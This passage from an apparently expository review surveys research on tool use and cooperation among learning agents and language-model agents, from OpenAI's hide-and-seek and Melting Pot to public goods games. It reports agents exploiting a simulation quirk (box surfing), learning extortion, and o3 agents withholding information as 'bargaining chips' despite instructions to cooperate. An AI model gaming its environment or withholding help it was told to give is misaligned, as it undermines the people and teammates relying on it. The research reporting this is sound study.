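The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box, which they call box surfing, worked because the simulation, oddly, let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If the agent grabbed the box under its feet, the box moved with it.

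Baker and colleagues measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and averaged the results over three training runs. The evidence therefore goes well beyond a few videos. The measurements changed as new strategies appeared, and each strategy countered something the opponents had recently learned. The shelters are tools by the working definition because the hiders position boxes to keep seekers out and block their view.

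However, agents trained with smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth stage, and those trained in arenas with less random variation went through fewer stages.

The hiders also had tens of millions of games to discover shelters, whereas the XLand agent first encountered an inaccessible floor during the test. In Quanta Magazine's article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asks whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce animals' ability to solve new problems on the spot. Hide-and-seek is strong evidence that agents can be fitted to a niche, but a few clips of the XLand ramp are too little to establish that agents can solve new problems on the spot.

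### Competition, curiosity and transfer

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use the objects out of curiosity, without opponents. In count-based exploration, the training program counts how often an agent has been in each situation and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the program counted only the positions of boxes, the agent moved them a lot. When it also counted details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. With this fuller information, random network distillation, which rewards agents for observations that produce large errors in a prediction network, did slightly better than count-based exploration.

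Movement is a crude measure, since an agent can push boxes around without using them as tools. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the curious agents moved objects in a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to prefer some arrangements of boxes to others, but curiosity rewarded any unfamiliar arrangement, useful or not.

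To find out whether the skills carried over, the researchers trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with some that had first trained on count-based exploration and others that started without useful training.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, discovering the right order for locking four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each of two walls. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as agents starting from scratch but learned slightly more slowly.

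The last result is striking because the agents had learned to build shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stored its skills in an entangled form that was difficult to adapt. The agents could build a shelter when playing hide-and-seek but had not learned a general skill of building shelters.

The XLand agents adapted better. On a selection of DeepMind's hand-written tasks, they initially scored 39 percent of the 900-point maximum. After 100 million more training steps (about 30 minutes), they scored 77 percent, while agents trained from scratch for the same time scored 9 percent. Practising many games may have made their skills easier to reuse, but the two sets of tests are too different to confirm this.

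Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, point out that OpenAI's agents only pushed and pulled their tools. Their own simulated arm had to grasp a stick and use it to drag an object that was out of reach. Over 100 episodes per tool, it succeeded 62 percent of the time with a T-shaped stick, 50 percent with an L-shaped one and 45 percent with a straight one. This is tool use under any definition, but the reward directly encouraged it by including points for reaching the tool, gripping it and touching the object with it. Less expectedly, the arm sometimes hit the object like a ball or threw the tool at it.

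### Tools on a simulated island

An October 2026 experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for tool use more thoroughly. Thirteen separate language-model agents, each Claude Opus 4.7 running in a coding assistant, controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. They had no assigned task, though a file described them as curious and easily bored. They read the positions of objects as text and moved by typing commands. The island and each agent's conversation reset every hour, but the agent's notes were kept.

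The agents stacked blocks and climbed them, and eight reached the Spire, the island's highest point. Nearly all discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced new blocks, an effect the researchers had built in for them to find. St. Amant and Horton would not count the climbing as tool use but would presumably count throwing the rock, because its impact produces the blocks.

Some of the agents' experiments went further than shuffling the three cubes. One agent noticed that objects flew unusually far when it threw them while jumping. It proposed that the objects picked up its speed, predicted that throwing while falling would shorten the flight, and confirmed this. The agents were sometimes too quick to explain what they saw. One decided that a ring flew well because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation did not model aerodynamics.

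Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents, and 13 new ones without notes, an hour on each of four set tasks. The 12 starting blocks are enough for only two five-block towers. Eight experienced agents built more than two, compared with two new agents. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, against 3.5 for new agents. The two groups scored about the same when tested on building a single tall tower.

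The researchers also erased particular techniques from an agent's notes and ran it five times on each task. One agent built an average of six towers with its notes on making blocks from the rock and two without them, while its other scores did not change. Another agent took 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire when it had its notes on jumping before a throw, and 19 minutes when it didn't. Six agents had discovered this technique, which the designers hadn't known their simulation allowed. A third agent got better at building towers when the researchers erased its false note that throwing was the only reliable way to stack blocks.

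These tests rule out many explanations that the XLand films leave open. The comparison with new agents shows that experience on the island mattered, and the erasures show which knowledge produced each success. The language model's training data surely described stacking and throwing, but the new agents used the same model, so training alone can't explain the difference.

### Using tools together

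Teammates in OpenAI's hide-and-seek shared the work, whereas each agent on the island was alone. When building a shelter, each hider often brought its own box to the site. When defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. These gains were much smaller than the increases in team size, though larger teams may have run out of boxes to lock.

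The hiders had cooperative competence, the ability to carry out a joint task. Their teamwork is much weaker evidence of a cooperative disposition, a tendency to help others when able. If a seeker saw one hider, every hider lost a point, so no hider ever had to choose between its own reward and a teammate's. A hider that left a teammate outside the shelter would lose as many points as the teammate did.

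In the main experiments, all the players ran on the same network. Agents with separate networks also reached all six stages, but needed more training. The shared network sheltered its teammates when it played a hider and broke into the hiders' shelters when it played a seeker, so whether it helped the hiders depended on the role it was being rewarded for. A better test of whether agents are disposed to help would reward each hider only for staying hidden itself and check whether it still made room for the others.

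In some newer simulations, the properties of objects make joint work necessary. In the text-based household of *GroundAct* (2025), an agent can perform actions such as cleaning or repairing only while it holds the right tool, and it can request help with an object that exceeds its capacity. *GroundAct* calls the resulting collaboration emergent because it follows from physical constraints. But an agent that asks for help with something it can't lift alone has an obvious reason of its own to cooperate.

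Agents can unintentionally help each other by sharing tools. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes self-interested agents that gather materials and build things such as crafting tables and furnaces. Agents in a group scored about the same overall as an agent on its own, but they were more likely to reach difficult goals, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. The study attributes this advantage to shared tools, because an agent that finds another agent's crafting table can skip the steps needed to build one. The agents had not learned by watching others, since adding an expert to observe brought no improvement.

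The agents used other agents' tables more often than their own, and the study suggests that they may favour these tables, perhaps unintentionally. This could be largely because, in a group of four that build equally often, three out of four tables belong to someone else. The builder gives up nothing when another agent uses its table, so this sharing is little evidence of what the agents would do if helping meant giving something up.

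## Learning agents with conflicting interests or unfamiliar partners

XLand's game of Chicken gave the players conflicting interests, but every co-player was a checkpoint of the same agent. An agent may do well in such a test because it is ready to cooperate, or only because its partner plays much as it does. Other experiments have tested learning agents where cooperating means giving something up, where the partner is unfamiliar, or both.

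### Gathering and Wolfpack

Game theorists usually describe a social dilemma with four payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

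1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an equal chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R or P > S: players have a reason to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting protects them from exploitation).

Chicken involves only greed, a game called Stag Hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both.

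These payoffs apply to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. Outside game theory, cooperating usually takes a long series of actions, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They trained some agents in settings that produced cooperation and others in settings that produced defection, had them play each other, and estimated the four payoffs from the rewards. If the estimated payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

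In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and a new apple appears some time after an agent takes one. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers measured defection by the rate of firing.

After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, they didn't learn to attack, because a single agent couldn't collect apples fast enough to benefit from being alone.

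In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is higher if both wolves are within that distance. Cooperation here means hunting together, which the wolves did more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the qualifying distance was longer. Some wolves met before the hunt, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

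### The effect of a larger network

Leibo and colleagues then kept the games the same and varied how much the agents valued later rewards, how much past experience they stored to learn from, and how large their neural networks were. Each agent used its own network to estimate the future reward from each action, and treated the other player as part of the environment.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
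|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row by a difference in which strategy is harder to carry out in each game. An agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but to attack, it must aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while a joint hunt requires coordination. A larger network made it easier to learn the harder strategy, which was defection in the apple game and cooperation in Wolfpack.

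The harder strategy must also earn the agent more reward. Even an agent with ample capacity to aim gains nothing from aiming when there are more apples than it can collect.

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it separately. One test would be to make the beam aim itself. If the difficulty of aiming is what matters, small networks should then attack about as often as large ones. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with 32 units in each of two hidden layers by default, and network size is a poor measure of competence across many tasks. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that more capable learners are always more cooperative. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not predict whether extra capacity makes agents more or less cooperative.

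### Why self-play produces poor partners

Two agents with the same goal may still fail to cooperate because they have never interacted. Self-play often fails to produce good teammates for humans, even though it has produced systems that beat human experts at Go without practising against them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why.

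In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the strongest possible opponent, and it does better than expected if the opponent plays worse. When two agents share a reward, a partner's mistake hurts both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner then chooses correctly, but the partner chooses wrongly and they get 1, the worst possible outcome.

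Self-play also leaves agents with arbitrary conventions. If two cooks can circle a kitchen in either direction, a pair that trains together will settle on one. Neither then gains by switching alone, so they get no practice with partners who prefer the other direction.

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation with unfamiliar partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it, and both earn 20 points per delivery. The researchers recorded people playing in five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained an agent with this imitator as its partner and compared it with agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

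The agents trained without human data scored very well with agents of the same type but far worse with a second imitator, built from separate recordings. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

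In a test with 60 people, the agent that had trained with the imitator did better than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people, unlike the imitator, worked out their partner's habits and adjusted to them. A team can therefore score well even when the human does all the adapting.

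### Many kitchens or many partners

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might need more general ways of coordinating, which could make self-play viable after all. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Jha and colleagues trained agents with one partner in many environments, whereas earlier work on zero-shot coordination with new partners had mostly used many training partners in a single environment.

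In one small game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. Agents from one self-play run might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while agents from another run learn the opposite. If a red agent from the first run plays with a blue agent from the second, both head for the same square. Training with many partners can teach an agent to take whichever square the other leaves free, but what it learns may fail if the squares move.

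Jha and colleagues trained their agent by self-play, changing the positions of the agents and squares in every episode. They then tested it on the original grid, which they had excluded from training, with partners from other training runs. It scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a player that responds perfectly to its partner. Random positions probably helped because a fixed rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares can be anywhere, so the agent had to attend to the squares and its partner.

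For the larger test, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable *Overcooked* kitchens. They compared their agent with two others designed to work with new partners, FCP and E3T, both trained in a single kitchen. FCP learned alongside a pool of agents saved at different stages of training. E3T played with a partner that sometimes acted at random, and learned to predict what other players would do. Each method was trained for three billion steps.

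FCP and E3T scored zero on 100 new kitchens, but the comparison is lopsided because each FCP or E3T agent had trained in only one kitchen. More surprisingly, the cross-environment agent outscored them with unfamiliar AI partners in the five original kitchens, where they had trained and it had not. Training the cross-environment agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved its score there but lowered its score in new ones.

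Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest of the original kitchens. The cross-environment agent scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. But people rated it the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it adapted even to people with poor plans, which avoided conflict but lowered the score somewhat.

XLand's training also combined an enormous variety of worlds with a small pool of partners. If the XLand agents got out of each other's way, that variety may be part of the reason. But the cooks in *Overcooked* share every reward, like the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, so the *Overcooked* experiment is good evidence that varied training makes agents better at cooperating, but not that it makes them inclined to cooperate.

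### Strangers with their own interests

Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind researchers released in the same month as XLand, combines unfamiliar partners with conflicting interests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 games for two to sixteen players. Agents train in a game as a group, and the researchers then place them in the same game with players they have never met, so a drop in performance must come from the new players.

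There are three kinds of test. In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, the trained agents are the minority and have to adapt to the unfamiliar agents' behaviour. In universalization mode, copies of a single agent fill every position, which shows whether its behaviour works if everyone adopts it. One agent that did well in a chemistry game failed the universalization test because it had learned a specialised role and relied on others to fill the other roles.

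The researchers trained a "selfish" and a "prosocial" version of each of three kinds of agent. Selfish agents received only their own reward, while prosocial agents shared rewards with the rest of their group. In Stag Hunt, a game that calls for cooperation, two of the three prosocial kinds scored about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but when playing with strangers, they scored closer to random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

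The prosocial agents also did worse overall, except in Clean Up. In this game, players earn points by eating berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no points directly. Only prosocial agents learned to play the game significantly better than at random.

These scores include only the rewards of the agents under test. When the researchers also measured the strangers' rewards, they found that strangers usually did better with prosocial agents, and often did better with agents whose own scores were low.

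### A contest for cooperative agents

In 2023, researchers used Melting Pot for a public contest that drew more than 100 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents. But the contest ranked teams by the average reward of their own agents, and this mismatch with the definition mattered.

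The contest used four games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game of competing for territory. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier result on 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winning entry used hand-written rules and no learning.

Its territory agents started by turning and firing a harmless beam in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that didn't do the same had to be an outsider. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains that the agents also watched for outsiders who happened to use the beam. A team member would fire it only on first seeing each of the eight other players, so anyone who fired it more than eight times was not on the team. The agents attacked any outsiders they could reach.

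In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest became full-time harvesters. The cleaners stopped when enough other players were in the water. In a scenario where outsiders would clean if they saw someone else cleaning, one group of agents used a similar line-up to identify each other, got the outsiders to start cleaning, and then left to eat.

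Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the other players badly off, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. One video shows two agents eliminating the only outsider and then sharing the territory. The organisers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the distinction between teammates and outsiders, and had not planned for programmers who would do so. They concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. Their next contest, the subject of *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), switched to language-model agents.

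XLand's main score has the same limitation because it also counts only the agent's own reward. Because people wrote the winning rules, the contest provides little evidence about what agents would learn by themselves. It does show that a group can cooperate closely while treating everyone else as a target.

### Cooperation from mutual pressure

Sharing rewards made Melting Pot's agents more cooperative but also exploitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish agents to cooperate in a game where such agents usually learn to defect. Surprisingly, this worked because the agents were vulnerable to exploitation.

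The game is a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat for 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does.

Each learning agent played half of its training games with another learning agent and half with fixed players. A fixed player has five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these at random, so the fixed players ranged from generous to ruthless. The agents could tell which kind of opponent they had only from how it played. Their networks kept a memory of the game so far, so they could work this out and adjust within an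 episode. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network's behaviour changes with what it has observed while its weights stay the same.

With this mix, agents trained by either of two reinforcement-learning methods came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players, the agents ended up defecting. The same happened when they kept the fixed players but told each agent at the start who its opponent was. An agent with that information can keep a separate policy for other learners and doesn't need to adjust to how a particular learner behaves.

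The researchers traced the path to cooperation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed players. It learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the most profitable response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it steered the frozen agent into cooperating while taking more than an equal share itself.
3. They took two extortionists and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and training then reinforced the change.

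Extortion works on an opponent that adapts because the opponent scores more by giving in, as a made-up strategy shows. Suppose the extortionist always defects after its opponent defects, but cooperates 75 percent of the time after its opponent cooperates. By cooperating, the opponent loses 1 point now but gets a 75 percent chance of receiving 2 points in the next round, worth 1.5 on average. It therefore does better by cooperating in every round except the last. An opponent that always cooperates averages 0.5 points a round, while the extortionist averages 1.25, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

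An opponent that never adapts can't be pressured this way, so extorting it gains nothing. When both players adapt and both extort, each finds that the other cooperates only in return for cooperation. Neither can keep its extra share, but both can get more than the zero that mutual defection would give them.

In the experiment, the extortionist trained with a standard method earned about 1.25, and the one trained with the researchers' own method earned about 0.9. The 1.25 matches the invented example only by coincidence, since that agent's play was irregular and apparently more complex. The standard method was also less stable in the third stage. Its agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection.

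Weis and colleagues see this as a scalable route to cooperation, because large language models also learn in context and train on varied behaviour. The evidence so far comes from one game with two possible actions. The agents' cooperation was also conditional. Partway through training, they mostly defected once they had identified an opponent as a fixed player that did not reward cooperation with cooperation. Such an agent cooperates with partners who can punish defection, but a partner who keeps cooperating regardless may fare badly.

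The XLand agents also had memories and had to infer what their co-players were like. But they trained with saved agents from earlier generations, which resembles the second stage more than the third. If the same mechanism had been at work, they would probably have learned to exploit their predecessors, which could not learn to resist. Mutual pressure therefore does not obviously explain cooperation in XLand.

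### Farmers and cheaters

Two players can respond directly to each other's defections, but in a larger group that shares a resource, an agent that stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors as much as the defectors. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) simulated such a group on a 30-by-30 grid with summers and winters.

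Three kinds of plant grow in the simulated environment: a nutritious plant, a worthless weed that crowds it out and makes it rare, and a wild plant that appears at random and provides a little food. Agents earn reward for what they eat and receive small penalties for their actions. They can carry water and seeds and remove weeds, but they get no reward for farming itself.

Groups of four agents learned to farm anyway. Over a million training episodes, they went from wandering in search of wild food to staying near the water and tending the nutritious plant. They removed weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter. They learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and they gave a lot of weight to later rewards.

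Both conditions had worked against cooperation in Gathering, where scarcity led to attacks and patient agents defected more. The difference makes sense because the two simulations reward different behaviour. In Gathering, firing at a rival takes time now but brings more apples later, while in the farming simulation agents invest their time in watering and weeding, which also feeds their neighbours. Patience helps agents learn any behaviour whose rewards come later. Scarcity gives them a reason to fight over apples when they can't grow more, and to grow food when they can.

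Farming did not appear in groups of more than about five agents. When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten. Hamon and colleagues attribute this limit to cheaters, who eat the crop without doing any of the work. As the group grows, a farmer gets a smaller share of its own crop, and eating other agents' crops becomes more attractive.

The researchers overcame the limit by letting successful policies spread. Agents produced a copy of themselves when their total reward passed an upper threshold and disappeared when it fell below a lower one. With copying, farming persisted as the population grew towards the maximum of 32, and the amount of the nutritious plant grew proportionally faster than the number of agents. Hamon and colleagues call this social learning and describe it as a "firewall" against cheaters.

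The copying rule doesn't obviously favor farmers over cheaters, because it copies any agent with enough reward, including a cheater that has eaten well by exploiting farmers. Copying may instead help mainly by passing on skill, since a farmer's copy doesn't have to discover farming in a crowd where experiments with seeds and water are rarely rewarded. To separate the two explanations, one could fill a large group with trained farmers, let them keep learning without copying, and see whether they stop farming.

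## Capability and cooperation in language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started as randomly initialised networks and learned from reward. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before it interacts with another agent, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and follow instructions. When two such models cooperate, they may be imitating people or doing what the prompt asks, so their cooperation is weaker evidence about the effect of general capability alone. But researchers can give these agents a goal in plain words and compare their behaviour with their scores on separate capability tests.

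Models trained on human text don't necessarily cooperate the way people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely downloadable models in a networked prisoner's dilemma that an earlier team had run with people. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, but copies of the model behaved more alike than people did. On a grid network, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.17 among people and 0.07 among the copies.

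### Sharing that costs nothing

In a social dilemma, an agent that doesn't cooperate may be pursuing its own reward. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this explanation by designing a simulation in which helping others doesn't reduce an agent's own reward. Ten agents, all running the same model, work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces.

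On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. All agents are instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others to do so.

An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so answering a colleague's request does not affect its revenue. A purely selfish agent would therefore be indifferent to answering, while an agent that follows its instructions should always answer.

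The best policy is to ask every holder for whatever is missing, send whatever anyone asks for, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following this policy averaged 204, slightly more because pieces spread during the game, so agents increasingly already had what they needed.

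The eight language models tested ranged from 6 to 79 percent of that ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while o3-mini, a smaller and weaker version, reached 50 percent. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The correlation between these ratings and performance was 0.16.

That correlation is weak evidence. With eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which is consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. The correlation is also based on completed tasks, which depend on skill as well as willingness to help. The reversal between o3 and o3-mini is better supported, since they averaged 34 and 103 tasks over five runs each, a difference far larger than the margin of error. It shows that a stronger model can make a worse team, but one pair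 of models can't establish a trend.

### Separating willingness from skill

To find out why teams failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece on each agent's behalf and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score suggests that they were unwilling to cooperate. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests a lack of competence.

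| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(All scores are percentages of the ceiling.)

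Capability and cooperation do not always go together. Teams of o3 agents did almost perfectly when help was guaranteed, but very badly when it depended on the agents answering each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but were bad at asking for help.

Even moderate withholding greatly hinders a task that needs four pieces. In the condition with automated requests, o3 agents answered 62 percent of requests. If each request independently had that chance of being answered and other agents held all four pieces, an agent would receive all four at the first attempt only about 15 percent of the time (0.62⁴).

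The test doesn't fully separate withholding from poor execution. Agents still had to submit their own tasks when requests were automated, and o3 submitted only 43 percent of the tasks for which it held every piece, compared with all of them when answers were automated. Dealing with other agents' requests, perhaps because there were so many, seems to have hurt its execution too, so withholding can't explain the whole shortfall.

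The score for o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 percent when its requests were automated, a change that should have helped it or at worst made no difference. In normal play it had answered 95 percent of requests, so the flood of automated requests may just have overwhelmed it, although Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate.

The agents' private notes support this distinction between o3 and o3-mini. Before acting, each agent wrote down its thoughts, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's notes, 8.1 percent of GPT-5 mini's, 0.1 percent of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

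One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and bargaining only delayed everyone. Notes like this may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause, but they fit the behaviour and suggest that o3 treated a shared project as a negotiation.

### Rules, bonuses and less information

The researchers also tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in the prompt. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid other agents' revenues, public system messages, and the agent's own earlier notes, in case comparisons had made agents competitive.

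The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, while the explicit policy raised it by 83 percent. GPT-5 mini gained more from the policy, which doubled its output, than from the bonus, which raised it by 75 percent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit rules help models that lack skill and incentives help models that lack willingness. This conclusion fits o3 better than GPT-5 mini, which the automation test had classed as skilled but unwilling. The rules also told agents to answer requests, so they could also have made agents more willing.

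Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's output, though only to 25 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 percent, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

Even with the bonus, an o3 team completed only half of what was possible. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different faults. The method still applies to them, because a team's score alone doesn't show whether an agent won't help or doesn't know how to ask.

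### Reasoning models and the common pot

Withholding help is harder to condemn when helping leaves the agent worse off. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models played a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

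Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. Each agent also received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven agents shared a pot, a contributed token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

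| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it.

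The three o3-mini results complicate this, because average contributions rose with more reasoning. They are the study's only comparison that varies the amount of reasoning within one model. Llama and o1-mini differ in size, training data and much else, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them. But o3-mini at high effort earned 37 tokens per round, including an allowance for rewards and punishments, which is less than the 40 its agents would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Costly punishment probably consumed the gains from their contributions.

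### When selfish agents should cooperate

A year later, the difference between ordinary and reasoning models had largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the agents played only once, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

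Unlike in the public goods study, every agent in this experiment had instructions to maximise its own points. An agent that follows this instruction should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so the defections are little evidence of what the models would do if they chose their own aims.

The researchers' main question was what happens when the rules make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They compared four ways of changing the game:

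- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Steady cooperation then earns 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while immediate defection earns 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7.
- **Reputation.** Each round brings a new partner, who can look at the player's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of the player's earlier partners.
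- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, such as cooperating only if both players have delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1 point and cooperating earns 2.

The agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The results are on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

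| Change to the game | Average result | Result after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to them. Without any change to the rules, selection eliminated the model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation, because models that did not cooperate earned less.

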